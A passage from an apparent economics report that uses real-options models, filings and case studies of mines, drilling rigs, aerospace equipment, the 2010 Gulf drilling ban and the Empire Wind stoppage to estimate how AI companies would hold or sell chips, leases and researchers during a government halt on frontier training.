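The Broadcom leases show how a firm can delay paying for capacity it cannot give up. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay its chip rent. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic put off $10 billion of rent for two years, it would then owe $11.9 billion. The extra $1.9 billion could be a good price for waiting out a halt, as long as Broadcom had to keep lending during it.

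Broadcom also bears part of the risk that the chips lose their value. A separate company has borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Cape Fear Advisors report that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described the arrangement as support for the chips' residual value, which is their worth when the lease ends. Lenders with such a guarantee have less reason to force a sale when chip prices fall.

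Anthropic commits to the building before the chips at its newest sites. By 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, but it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Global Data Center Hub quotes the company's plan to reserve data centres early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". This resembles the cheap first step of getting permits and a grid connection before a halt ends.

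Some of Anthropic's power and building contracts last 20 years, while its Broadcom chip leases last five. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, and its fuel bill has no upper limit. Switching a site off would save the fuel cost, but Anthropic would still owe the rest.

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana looks more flexible. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80 per cent of it, and that Meta would lease the site for four years at first, with the right to renew. Being able to leave after four years instead of twenty would help a company facing a halt.

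In return, Meta agreed that if it leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, it may have to pay the owners some or all of the difference, up to a cap. For example, if the agreed amount were $20 billion and the site were worth $12 billion, Meta would owe up to $8 billion. In normal times, Meta would probably leave because it had found something better, and another AI company might want the site. Meta would be most likely to leave during a halt, and leaving would cost it the most then because few other companies would want the site.

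Nvidia has made a similar promise to CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy the data-centre capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to its customers, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion that CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025. CoreWeave in effect holds an option to sell computing time to Nvidia.

Nvidia's $6.3 billion promise to pay for CoreWeave's unused capacity protects CoreWeave if it loses one large customer. During a halt, Nvidia would have to pay for CoreWeave's empty data centres while its own chip sales were falling. With quarterly revenue above $100 billion, it could easily afford that, but it could not make the same promise to the whole industry.

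### What a chip earns and costs

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is no longer the company's best chip, but it has the longest public record of rental prices. Scher and colleagues put its purchase price at about $31,000, including a share of the server.

Renting an H100 chip cost around $8 an hour in 2023, when few were available. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put the rent under one-year contracts at about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of almost 40 per cent in five months for a four-year-old design. Anthropic's third-quarter costs suggest that computing was still scarce in September.

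An H100 draws up to 700 watts. A reasonable average for a busy chip, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling, is 1.3 kilowatts. The other inputs to the estimate are assumed prices: 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, $150 a month per kilowatt of data-centre space, and $300 a year for repairs and staff.

| Yearly cost of one H100, in dollars | Running | Idle |
|---|---|---|
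| Electricity | 900 | 0 |
| Space and reserved power | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Repairs, staff and security | 300 | 200 |
| Total | 3,500 | 2,500 |

Switching the chip off saves only about $1,000 a year. If customers keep it busy 80 per cent of the time, or about 7,000 hours, it needs to earn only 14 cents an hour to be worth running. Mothballing chips therefore makes little sense unless the law forbids all other uses or no customers want them. The factory in the earlier example was worth mothballing only if upkeep cost less than a fifth of what it cost to run, whereas the chip's idle cost is about 70 per cent of its running cost.

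A firm that owns its building might count the space as free, since nobody else may want it during a halt. The idle cost then falls to about $200 a year, but the chip still has to earn only 14 cents an hour to be worth running.

### How long a chip keeps its value

There is no public exchange for used AI chips, so their resale value has to be estimated from what a buyer could earn with them. Suppose the rent falls at a rate of 30 per cent a year, the running cost stays at $3,500 a year, and the buyer wants a 10 per cent return. An H100 that is busy 80 per cent of the time is then worth about $21,800 at a rent of $2.35 an hour and $12,200 at $1.70. The 38 per cent rise in rents over those five months thus added almost 80 per cent to the chip's value, because the running cost did not change.

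Company accounts provide a rough check on resale values. Accountants usually spread the cost of a chip evenly over its expected life. CoreWeave uses six years, so a chip bought for $31,000 would have a book value of about $20,700 after two years. With a three-year life, it would be about $10,300. After allowing for selling costs, a resale value of $10,000 to $20,000 seems fair for a two-year-old H100 in normal times.

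People have argued publicly over the choice between three and six years since at least 2025. In November of that year Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, accused the big cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming useful lives that were too long. He pointed out that Nvidia releases new designs about once a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made a similar point that March, joking that once the newer Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, nobody would take chips of the H100's generation even for free.

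The companies have disagreed about how long servers last. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, and gave the pace of AI development as a reason. Meta lengthened its assumed server life to five and a half years.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, answered the critics in late 2025 by saying that the company's A100 chips, which came out in 2020, were all rented. He also said that when one customer's contract for H100s ended, CoreWeave rented the chips out again for about 95 per cent of the original price. Intrator has an incentive to say this because his company sells computing, but the rise in rents a few months later supports him.

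The argument for a long life is that an old chip can still run a finished model. Training the largest models needs the best chips working closely together, whereas answering a customer's question may need only a handful. On the costs above, an H100 covers its running cost at a rent of 50 cents an hour, so its rent could fall by almost 80 per cent from the March level before the owner had a reason to scrap it.

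At 60 cents an hour, the chip in this calculation is busy and slightly profitable, but a buyer would pay only about $200 for it, which is less than its value in the accounts. Intrator can be right that old chips keep working while Burry is right that some owners value them too highly. For a firm choosing between holding and selling, whether the chips are overvalued matters more than whether they still work.

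A shortage of electricity can lead owners to retire chips early. If a site has a fixed supply of power and a newer chip does three times as much work per kilowatt, the owner loses money by running the old one. During a halt, many sites might have power to spare, so owners would have less reason to replace old chips. Models would also stop getting larger. Both effects should keep old chips in use longer, though they would not necessarily raise the price of the computing those chips do.

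With a six-year life, the two-year-old chip loses 25 per cent of its remaining value in the next year. In the rental calculation it loses about 41 per cent, because the rent falls but the running cost does not. A range of 25 to 40 per cent roughly covers both.

### The rule with real prices

With these figures, the hold-or-sell rule, L(V − S) ≥ c + (r + d)S, still needs an interest rate and a resumption value.

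The Broadcom notes suggest that 10 per cent is a sensible interest rate, and the chip leases suggest a similar one. Forlini puts the rent over five years at $125.2 billion without interest. If these are the leases that Reuters put at $161.2 billion, and the rent is paid in five equal yearly payments, the interest rate is about 9 per cent.

No filing contains a resumption value, but it can be roughly estimated from the income lost while waiting for a replacement. At the March rent, a firm loses about $6,500 after running costs over a six-month wait and about $9,700 over nine months. The table therefore assumes that the resumption value is $6,000 to $10,000 higher than the resale value. The gap would be wider if training were worth much more to the firm than the market rent, or if every firm tried to buy at once.

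The inputs that favour selling are a resale value of $20,000, a resumption value of $26,000 and an annual loss of value of 40 per cent. The inputs that favour holding are a resale value of $10,000, a resumption value of $20,000 and an annual loss of value of 25 per cent.

| What the chip does during the halt | Longest expected halt, inputs favour selling | Longest expected halt, inputs favour holding |
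|---|---|---|
| Stands idle, at $2,500 a year | 6 months | 20 months |
| Earns just enough to cover its running cost | 7 months | 34 months |
| Rents for $1 an hour | 11 months | No limit |
| Rents for $2.35 an hour | No limit | No limit |

The range is wide because each column combines several inputs that all push the result in the same direction, which is unlikely in practice. Even so, an idle H100 is not worth keeping through an expected halt of more than about 20 months, while a chip that earns the March rent is worth keeping for as long as that rent lasts.

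The last row is less surprising given that a buyer pays for the income a chip will earn. An owner who can earn the same income gains nothing by selling and has to pay a fee. A firm should therefore sell mainly when somebody else can earn more from the chips, perhaps because they have more customers or cheaper power.

The resale values in the table come from a market without a halt. If a halt pushed rents down to $1 an hour for everyone, the chip would be worth about $3,300 by the same calculation, and most firms would do better to hold than to sell. A firm that wants to get close to $20,000 probably has to sell before the market expects a halt.

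The calculation is simpler for leased capacity. Anthropic owes the rent whether or not it keeps using the chips, so the rent should not count as a holding cost. The resale value is what another company would pay to take over the lease or rent the chips, and it could be zero if the contract forbids both. In that case, the firm should keep the capacity and find a use for it, even if it expects the halt to last for many years. AI companies with contracts like Anthropic's would thus keep more computing power than the table suggests, for as long as they could pay the rent.

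### What a ban would do to the contracts

Filings describe what a company owes in normal times. Computing contracts often contain clauses for events outside the parties' control or for changes in the law, but companies can redact sensitive terms from the contracts they file. It is not public whether a ban on training would release Anthropic from its minimum payments.

A halt probably would not excuse Anthropic from paying Google for computing if running existing models stayed legal. Google could still supply the computing, and Anthropic could still use it for some purposes. American courts rarely excuse a buyer just because its purchase has become less useful. Contract clauses covering outside events also commonly leave the duty to pay in place.

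A stricter halt could cancel much of an AI company's computing bill, which a mild halt might leave it owing in full. MIRI's draft treaty would require inspectors to order a data centre to switch off if they could not verify its work. The supplier could not then lawfully deliver, and Anthropic would have a much better argument for not paying. If the bill were cancelled, the suppliers and their lenders would bear the loss.

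The evidence also comes mostly from one company, Anthropic, which rents nearly all its capacity. Google, Meta and Microsoft own much of theirs and can use it for search, advertising or cloud customers. OpenAI, the other firm whose business depends most on frontier models, has not yet published a prospectus, and Parekh expects its share sale next year. Until then, OpenAI will have disclosed much less than Anthropic about which computing bills it could stop paying.

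## Statistical studies of mines, rigs, machinery and workers

Anthropic's filing shows what an AI company owes, but not what it would do with capacity it could no longer use as planned. Owners of gold mines, drilling rigs and aircraft factories have faced such decisions many times, and economists have compared their choices with the predictions of real options models. Firms usually react in the direction the models predict. The evidence on how strongly they react is more mixed, and the standard models don't include some of the differences between firms.

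### Gold mines that stayed shut

Moel and Tufano's *When are real options exercised?* (1999), a draft of a study they published in 2002, is the most direct test of the mothballing model. They followed 285 developed gold mines in North America from 1988 to 1997 and searched company reports and news stories to find out when and why mines closed. This let them separate the 86 closures for economic reasons from those that followed a strike, a flood or the ore running out.

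Between 1988 and 1993 the gold price fell from about $470 an ounce to $330, and the share of usable mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 per cent. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. Moel and Tufano counted only 10 reopenings for economic reasons in the decade.

They then estimated how a mine's chance of being open depended on the gold price, the mine's costs and whether it had been open the year before. In the table, "high" means one standard deviation above the average.

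| Mine | Chance that an open mine is still open a year later | Chance that a closed mine is open a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 91.5% | 16.0% |
| Gold price $10 an ounce higher | 92.8% | 18.3% |
| High cost per ounce mined | 84.1% | 8.5% |
| High fixed costs | 97.5% | 34.0% |

The gap between the two columns reflects the range of inaction. If the odds of reopening stayed the same every year, a closed mine of average quality would stay shut for about six years.

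Bad mines could produce the same gap, since they are more likely both to close and to stay closed. Moel and Tufano allowed for this by giving each mine its own term in the estimate. The pattern also held when they excluded 46 mines that had produced nothing for at least two years and might have been abandoned.

Fixed costs are a rough stand-in for what an owner would pay to maintain a closed mine. Owners with high fixed costs kept their mines running, as the theory predicts, because closing would have saved them little. Keeping an H100 chip idle costs about 70 per cent as much as running it, so this result supports the view that AI firms would look for other work for their chips before switching them off.

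The effect of volatility matters most for testing the theory, because a manager who knew nothing about options and closed any mine expected to lose money would also respond to the gold price and to costs, but not to volatility. The real-options model predicts that a more volatile price makes both open and closed mines more likely to stay as they are. Moel and Tufano found that high volatility raised an open mine's chance of staying open from 91.5 to 94.0 per cent, a small effect in the predicted direction. They found no statistically significant effect for closed mines, as might be expected with so few reopenings.

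They also used the data up to 1996 to forecast which mines would be open in 1997. The model was right for 91 per cent of mines, against 72 per cent for a guess that nothing would change. That difference was not statistically significant, but the model identified 78 per cent of the mines that opened or closed. Versions of the model without volatility forecast substantially worse.

Whether a mine stayed open also depended on its owner's other businesses. In one version of the estimate, an open mine had a 65 per cent chance of staying open if its owner had several mines, but only 37 per cent if it was the owner's only one. Mines also stayed open longer when the owner's other mines were cheap to run. Nearby mines had no more effect than distant ones, which is evidence against shared equipment as the explanation. Moel and Tufano suspect that firms were using profits from good mines to keep weak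 ones open.

If AI companies behave the same way, Google or Meta would probably run a loss-making cluster for longer than a company that depends on frontier models for its income, even if both had the same chips and expected the same halt.

### Warm rigs and cold rigs

Offshore drilling rigs resemble AI chips more than mines do. Rigs are expensive machines that their owners rent out by the day, at rates that can collapse. Corts (2008), in *Stacking the Deck*, studied how differences between owners and between rigs affected idling and reactivation during the price cycle of 1998–2000. The industry calls idling "stacking". Owners can warm-stack a rig, which means laying off some of the crew, or cold-stack it, which means laying off everybody and stopping all operations.

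*A logit model for the lay-up decision in the north sea Offshore* (2017), a master's thesis, studied North Sea rigs from 2010 to early 2017. Owners of jackups, which are rigs that stand on the seabed, were less likely to idle young ones that could work in deeper water. Companies with several rigs in the area were also less likely to idle them, which fits the finding on owners of several gold mines.

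In *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, Martin and Brandão put approximate prices on each choice for a large drillship, a floating rig for deep water.

| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying a new drillship | 346.5 |
| Running it for a year | 45.6 |
| Idling it | 2.0 |
| Maintaining it for a year while idle | 5.5 |
| Restarting it | 60.0 |
| Income from scrapping it | 30.7 |

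Upkeep is only 12 per cent of the running cost, so a drillship is a good candidate for mothballing. Many owners mothballed theirs after the oil price crashed in 2014. In December 2018, 52 of the world's 109 finished drillships stood idle, 34 of them warm and 18 cold. Martin and Brandão calculated that daily rates were too low to justify building a ship or restarting one, but that owners were right not to scrap the idle ones.

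The hold-or-sell rule gives the same result. If the owner would otherwise have to buy a new ship when demand recovered, keeping an idle one saves $286.5 million after restart costs. At 5 per cent interest, keeping it is better than scrapping it even if the expected wait is 36 years. The equivalent limit for holding an idle H100 rather than selling it was between 6 and 20 months.

The 36 years can't be taken literally, because the calculation assumes that an idle ship does not deteriorate. Customers doubt this assumption. In an industry survey reported by the Journal of Petroleum Technology, 86 per cent of oil companies preferred not to hire a rig that had been idle for a year. Forestieri's *Cold-stacked or dead-stacked* describes drillships that were sold to buyers outside the drilling business after more than five years idle.

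An owner can pay to slow the decline. According to Shinn's *Pay now or pay later*, keeping a drillship or similar rig warm costs $40,000 to $60,000 a day, compared with about $150,000 when it is drilling. Martin and Brandão put upkeep at only $15,000 a day. An AI company could similarly keep a cluster powered and have engineers test it, or drain the cooling system and send the engineers home.

Crews also lose skill while rigs sit idle. *Reactivation of idled resources in uncertain environments* studies Texas drilling firms between 2010 and 2022. When demand was uncertain, firms were less likely to restart idle rigs, as the models predict. The effect was weaker for the most skilled firms. The paper attributes this to complex routines being the easiest to forget, which means the most skilled firms lose the most by waiting. Firms that had restarted many rigs before were more willing to wait,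 perhaps because they knew they could restart efficiently later.

A skilled drilling company can protect its routines by going back to work early, but an AI company under a halt would have to protect its own by giving its engineers permitted work that resembled large training runs. Owners in these studies idled their rigs because demand was weak, whereas the US government forbade some drilling outright during its 2010 moratorium in the Gulf of Mexico.

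### Waiting when prices or policies are uncertain

Moel and Tufano found that volatility had only a small effect on existing mines. The effect on new investment looks stronger. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, compared oil drilling in Texas with the oil price volatility that traders expected, which he inferred from the prices of options on oil futures. When expected volatility changed, firms changed their drilling by about as much as was optimal under the theory. Firms that ignored volatility would have lost a significant amount of money.

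Traders' expectations of volatility also explained drilling better than past volatility did, so the firms seem to have looked ahead. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that companies behave as the models predict, whether or not their managers have heard of them. But the setting is unusually favourable. Drillers make the same decision repeatedly, a futures market gives them a public forecast of the risk, and Kellogg studied only fields operated by a single firm, which leaves out competition.

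Dossani and Elder (2024) found in *Uncertainty and investment* that greater uncertainty about the oil price significantly reduced drilling. They used weekly counts of American oil rigs since 2012, by which time the industry had moved to shale.

Slade (2018) estimated the prices at which firms went ahead with new copper mines and found the opposite effect, that greater uncertainty lowered the price for many of them. A copper mine takes years to build, while an oil well takes weeks to drill, so the most likely explanation is the one Bar-Ilan and Strange gave for slow projects. A data centre's build time falls between the two, and these results do not settle whether uncertainty would make its owner more or less willing to invest.

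Firms also respond to each other's decisions. Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, studied gas-drilling projects worth $107.9 billion in North American shale fields. A firm was much more likely to drill if its peers were drilling, and the peers' decisions explained as much as volatility and similar variables did. Neighbouring firms share the same gas price and often the same rock, so they might drill at the same time without influencing each other. Decaire and colleagues accounted for this using local differences in the peers' own projects.

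Imitating a neighbour may be sensible if their well reveals something about the gas. During a halt, a rival's sale of chips might seem similarly informative, even if the rival sold only because it needed the cash.

Uncertainty about a halt is more like political uncertainty than uncertainty about oil prices. Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, compared the investment of American companies with an index of uncertainty about economic policy. The index combines newspaper coverage, the number of tax laws about to expire and disagreement among economic forecasters. The quarterly data run from 1987 to 2013, according to a CFA Institute summary (2016).

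A doubling of the economic policy uncertainty index was associated with a fall of about 8.7 per cent in the rate of investment, according to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). The index nearly tripled during the financial crisis of 2008–09, and Gulen attributes almost a third of the 32 per cent fall in investment to this rise in uncertainty. The effect grew for four or five quarters and lasted for up to eight. Once the uncertainty cleared, firms took two to three years to catch up.

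Recessions make policy uncertain and also cut investment, so the average effect of policy uncertainty on investment could be misleading. Gulen and Ion tried to remove the part of the policy uncertainty index that reflects general economic trouble, partly by comparing it with the same index for Canada. More convincingly, they found that policy uncertainty had a much stronger effect on firms whose investments were harder to reverse. A recession hurts nearly every firm, but the option to wait is worth most to a firm that could not get its money back. The effect was also stronger for firms that depended on government spending.

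The 8.7 per cent figure is a poor guide to how AI companies would respond to the threat of a halt. It is an average across thousands of firms and every kind of economic policy, most of which barely affect any given company, whereas a halt could shut down an AI company's main activity. The differences between firms are more useful. They suggest that if a halt looked likely, AI companies would cut back first on custom-built sites and long leases, and last on standard chips that they could sell.

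### What used machinery fetches

How much a firm can recover by selling depends on who else can use the asset. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) studied some of the many American aerospace plants that closed after the Cold War and traced their equipment, piece by piece, to its buyers. Other aerospace companies bought more than their usual share of it and paid more than outsiders did. Even allowing for age, the equipment sold for far less than its replacement cost, and more specialised machines sold at larger discounts. Shutting down and selling everything took several years.

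In the working-paper version of their study, Ramey and Shapiro (1998) estimated that equipment leaving the aerospace industry sold for only a third of its replacement cost. The sample is small and comes from one shrinking industry, so the figure could have been a special case.

Amir Kermani and Yueran Ma showed in 2023 that it was not. In *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, they gathered the estimates of break-up value that American companies file when they reorganise in bankruptcy. In the average industry, buildings and equipment would sell for about a third of their book value. Assets that were easy to move, long-lasting and standardised would sell for a larger share. In industries with more specialised assets, firms sold off less, and uncertainty had a stronger effect on their investment. A company that wants a court to let it carry on has a reason to understate its break-up value,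 but Ramey and Shapiro got a similar figure from actual sales.

The discount has several causes. A buyer pays only for the features it can use, so a bakery will not pay extra for an oven that can cure aircraft parts. The firms that could use every feature are usually in the same industry, and the slump that forced the sale has left them short of money too. Moving and reinstalling a machine costs money. Buyers also worry that a used machine has faults that only the seller knows about.

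A standard Nvidia server is at the easy end of this range, because thousands of companies know how to use it. The fast network that joins tens of thousands of chips for training is more like the aerospace equipment, because a company that answers customers' queries on eight chips at a time has little use for it. Google's own AI chips fall in between, because they run finished models well but fewer companies have software for them. A half-finished data centre has hardly any use until somebody completes it. Unreleased models and training code may be the most specialised assets of all, since the only obvious buyers are rivals who are also bound by the halt.

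The aerospace discount can be applied to chip prices as a stress test. If a two-year-old H100 with a book value of $20,700 sold for a third of that, the owner would get $6,900. If the chip loses 30 per cent of its value a year and replacing it at the end of the halt would cost the full $20,700, the owner should keep it idle rather than sell it when the expected halt is 2.6 years or less.

That is longer than the 6 to 20 months in the earlier calculation, because there is less to gain by selling. A discount this deep is unlikely while running existing models stays legal and customers want more of it. If a halt also restricted running existing models, even a third might be optimistic.

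The aerospace sales were also slow, whereas the hold-or-sell rule assumes that the firm can sell on the day it decides to. At the usual rates of ageing, a batch of chips that takes a year to sell will fetch 25 to 40 per cent less. A firm that thinks it may need to sell should therefore start looking for buyers well before selling becomes the better choice under the rule.

### Keeping people who can leave

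Firms in a slump often keep more workers than they need, which economists call labour hoarding. The usual explanation goes back to Walter Oi's 1962 article *Labor as a Quasi-Fixed Factor*. Oi pointed out that when a firm lays off a worker, it loses what it spent on hiring and training and must spend it again in the recovery. The firm should therefore keep some workers whose current output is worth less than their pay, and start any layoffs with workers who were cheap to train.

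Jon Fay and James Medoff estimated the extent of labour hoarding in 1985 by asking managers at 168 American factories about their latest downturn. At the low point, the typical factory paid for about 8 per cent more hours of production work than its output required. About half of the extra hours went to other useful work, such as maintenance and training, so the factory was hoarding about 4 per cent.

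These estimates come from managers and describe ordinary recessions, in which most of the work continued. During a halt, an AI company might have no legal use for the main skill of several hundred employees.

When a worker's skills are useful at only one firm, both the worker and the firm lose if the worker leaves. Daniel Hamermesh's *Plant Closings, Labor Demand and the Value of the Firm* tested a model based on this idea, using American household data for 1977 to 1981. In the model, such skills raise the firm's value and partly protect it from closing when demand falls, and workers' pay grows more slowly in bad times. The results supported most of the model's predictions. AI researchers probably give their employers less of this protection, because rivals can use most of what the researchers know and will pay for it.

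The hold-or-sell rule applies to a single researcher as well as a whole team, with the cost of finding a replacement as the resumption value. In this invented example, a researcher earns $1 million a year and does permitted work worth $600,000, so keeping them costs a net $400,000 a year. Replacing them would cost $1 million in recruitment and lost time. The firm should therefore keep them if the resumption rate is at least 0.4, an expected halt of 2.5 years or less. The table varies the example, with interest at 10 per cent.

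| Case | Longest expected halt |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 2.5 years |
| Even chance that a laid-off researcher would return at no extra cost | 1.25 years |
| Laying off a researcher costs $500,000 in severance | 4.3 years |
| The same severance, and researchers quit at a rate of 20 per cent a year | 6 years |
| Permitted work worth $900,000, no severance | 10 years |

Severance acts like a negative resale value. In the fourth case, quitting makes the firm more willing to wait because it owes no severance to workers who quit. As with chips, having useful work that the halt permits makes the biggest difference.

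An average quitting rate can hide the loss of the people who matter most. If a project depends on five researchers and each has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all five are still there after two years is about 20 per cent.

The firm can pay people to stay, and the amount worth paying depends on how much they would cost to replace. In the basic example with a resumption rate of 1, if a bonus would cut a researcher's quitting rate from 30 to 10 per cent a year, the firm should pay up to about $86,000 a year for it. If the researcher would cost $10 million to replace, that limit rises to about $1.4 million. A firm that gave everybody the same bonus would overpay most of its staff and still lose the few it could not replace.

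Some laboratories also pay departing researchers to stay away from competitors. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used noncompete clauses for some of its staff in Britain, who stayed on the payroll while they were barred from joining competitors, for six months in some cases and up to a year in others. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research leader then at Microsoft, wrote that somebody from DeepMind contacted him every week in despair about how to escape. Google said it used the clauses selectively. It has not said how many people they cover or what they cost.

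Noncompete clauses would be of limited use in a halt. A rival could not put a new recruit to work on frontier training until the halt ended, and a one-year ban that started on the first day of the halt would expire before the end of a longer one. The ban also would not bring the researcher back. California, where several leading AI companies are based, does not enforce such clauses against employees. Companies also cannot simply agree not to recruit each other's staff. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Google, Apple and several other technology companies end such agreements.

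### Ore keeps, but chips do not

A gold mine loses little by waiting, because the gold stays where it is. In one of Moel and Tufano's estimates, a closed mine with average reserves had a 24 per cent chance of being open a year later, while one with reserves one standard deviation larger had a 96 per cent chance. A large stock of two-year-old chips would not give an AI company the same reason to wait, because newer designs reduce its value every year.

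The long closures in mining are therefore a poor guide to how long firms would keep idle chips. Average closed mines reopened at a rate of about 16 per cent a year. If a halt ended at the same rate, the expected wait would be nearly six years. With a resale value of 100, annual upkeep of 10 and interest at 10 per cent, an asset that did not age would be worth holding if its resumption value was at least 215. For chips that lost 30 per cent of their value a year, the threshold would be 387, and few firms could expect a premium of that size. The evidence from mines applies much better to buildings and grid connections, which age slowly.

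The mining data cannot show how likely a halt is to end, because mine owners choose when to reopen, while an AI company would have to wait for a government. The data also describe the average behaviour of hundreds of mines. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so one firm's debts or the departure of one research team could affect total capacity more than any pattern found in these studies.

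## Government halts of drilling, wind farms and chip exports

The US government suspended deepwater oil drilling in 2010, stopped work on half-built wind farms in 2025, and restricted Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China from April 2025. In each case, the firms did not know when they could resume, and some did not know whether they ever could.

Three hand-picked cases can illustrate how firms behave while they wait. They cannot measure how often firms hold, move or give up their capacity.

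### The drilling ban of 2010

An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers on 20 April 2010 and caused a major oil spill. On 28 May the US Interior Department suspended most new drilling in water more than 500 feet deep for six months. Wells already producing oil could continue. A court blocked the order on 22 June, and on 12 July the department issued a revised one that would end on 30 November, or earlier if the department resolved its concerns about safety, containing blowouts and responding to spills.

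Firms therefore had a latest end date for the halt, if they believed it. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a report by several federal agencies, found that 41 of the 46 deepwater rigs in the Gulf on the day of the explosion were still there on 10 September. The agencies expected that, on average over the six months, 15 rigs would keep working, 27 would stand idle in the Gulf and four would be elsewhere.

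Most crews stayed too. The agencies estimated that about 2,000 of the 9,700 rig workers would lose their jobs or leave the region. That includes everyone on the rigs that left, many of whom probably kept their jobs and moved with the rig. The agencies assumed that employers would keep more than 80 per cent of the workers on the idle rigs in place, based on interviews with firms that had first-hand knowledge of more than half of the Gulf's floating rigs. The firms said that these skilled workers would be expensive to replace, and many gave them maintenance and upgrading work. This is far more labour hoarding than the 4 per cent that Fay and Medoff found in factories.

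Contracts explain part of this patience. On the agencies' assumptions, drilling with one of the affected rigs cost an oil company about $644,000 a day, half of it rent. When work stopped, the company still owed the rent but saved nearly all of the rest. An idle rig cost about $2.4 million a week, and 27 of them cost about $64 million. Much of that money went to the contractors who owned the rigs, so they lost much less by waiting than the oil companies did.

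Some customers tried to get out of their contracts. Devon Energy declared force majeure, claiming that an event outside its control had excused it from its contract for the rig Ocean Endeavor. It still paid $31 million to end the contract a year early, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Ocean Endeavor to leave Gulf of Mexico for work off Egypt* (2010). The rig's owner, Diamond Offshore, sent it to Egypt. The bank UBS estimated that the rig's daily rate fell from $267,000 to $225,000, but that the termination fee raised the owner's income to $285,000 a day. An AI company that wanted to leave a computing contract during a halt might reach a similar settlement, since both sides would be unsure how a court would rule.

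Reuters' *Transocean rig leaving Gulf of Mexico for Egypt* reported that the Norwegian oil company Statoil kept its rig, the Discoverer Americas, in use by sending it to Egypt for five months at $486,000 a day, only $4,000 a day more than it had been paying. The rig returned to the Gulf in March 2011, as the contract had provided. A firm could lease out a chip cluster on similar terms and keep most of its resumption value if the lease ended at about the right time.

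### What happened to jobs

The agencies estimated that the ban would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. They calculated that a $1.8 billion fall in drilling spending, at about $92,000 per job, would normally mean nearly 20,000 fewer jobs. They then judged that the actual loss would be 40 to 60 per cent of that number, because the ban was temporary and BP, the oil company responsible for the well, was spending heavily on the clean-up.

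Earlier forecasts of job losses ran as high as 46,000, mainly because forecasters assumed that employers would dismiss nearly all the rig workers. The Interior Department's preliminary estimate was 23,000.

In 2014, Joseph Aldy, a Harvard economist who had worked in the White House during the spill, found that employment and wages in Louisiana's coastal parishes, particularly the most oil-dependent ones, had risen relative to what would otherwise have been expected. His estimate covers the combined effect of the spill, the ban and the clean-up, so it does not show that the ban was harmless. BP said it spent over $8 billion on the response in the first three months of the ban, while the agencies estimated that drilling spending fell by about $1 billion over the same period. An AI halt would be unlikely to bring new spending that so far exceeded the lost business.

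### The long wait for permits

The government lifted the ban on 12 October 2010, seven weeks early. But companies still needed permits to drill, and to get them they had to meet safety rules the Interior Department had introduced on 30 September, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. The head of the offshore regulator had said the first new permits would come by the end of the year, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *First deep-water oil drilling permit since Gulf oil spill plays it safe*.

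The regulator, then called BOEMRE, approved the first deepwater drilling permit after the ban on 28 February 2011 (BOEMRE, 2011). The ban had lasted 137 days, and the industry waited another 139 for this permit. It only let Noble Energy continue a well it had started four days before the explosion. On 21 March, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Approves First Gulf of Mexico Deepwater Exploration Plan* (2011) announced the first approval of a new exploration plan, submitted by Shell.

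Rigs kept leaving during this second wait. Reuters' *FACTBOX-Deepwater rigs moved out of the Gulf of Mexico* (2011) lists eight that had moved or were due to move by June 2011. Four of these moves came after the ban had formally ended. One rig, the Clyde Boudreaux, was due to go to Brazil for a year at what Reuters called a knock-down rate of $290,000 a day. The Pelican Institute's *Ten Oil Rigs Have Exited Gulf Since Obama Moratorium Went Into Effect* gives a higher count, based on a list from a senator who opposed the ban.

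Drilling recovered slowly. The Louisiana Department of Natural Resources' *Louisiana OCS Rig Count at 43* counts rigs in both shallow and deep federal waters off the state. An average of 42 were working there in the three months before the ban. The count fell as low as 11, averaged about 27 through 2011, and passed 42 only about two years after the ban began. The ban did not cover the shallow-water rigs, but they also needed permits under the new rules.

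A firm applying the hold-or-sell rule should therefore ask when it will be able to resume work, which may be well after the halt legally ends. In the main chip example, holding pays if the expected halt is no longer than 1.6 years. If the firm had to wait another 139 days after the halt for a licence to train, that limit would fall to about one year, because its chips would lose value and cost money during the wait.

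### Empire Wind and a deadline at sea

The companies building wind farms had much less information. The Norwegian energy company Equinor, formerly Statoil, is building Empire Wind off Long Island to supply 500,000 New York homes. On 16 April 2025, when the project was about a third complete, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), one of BOEMRE's successors, ordered Equinor to stop all work at sea until the bureau had finished a review. Equinor (2025) put the project's book value at about $2.5 billion, including a port terminal in Brooklyn. If the project stopped entirely, the company would have to repay a $1.5 billion loan and pay termination fees to suppliers.

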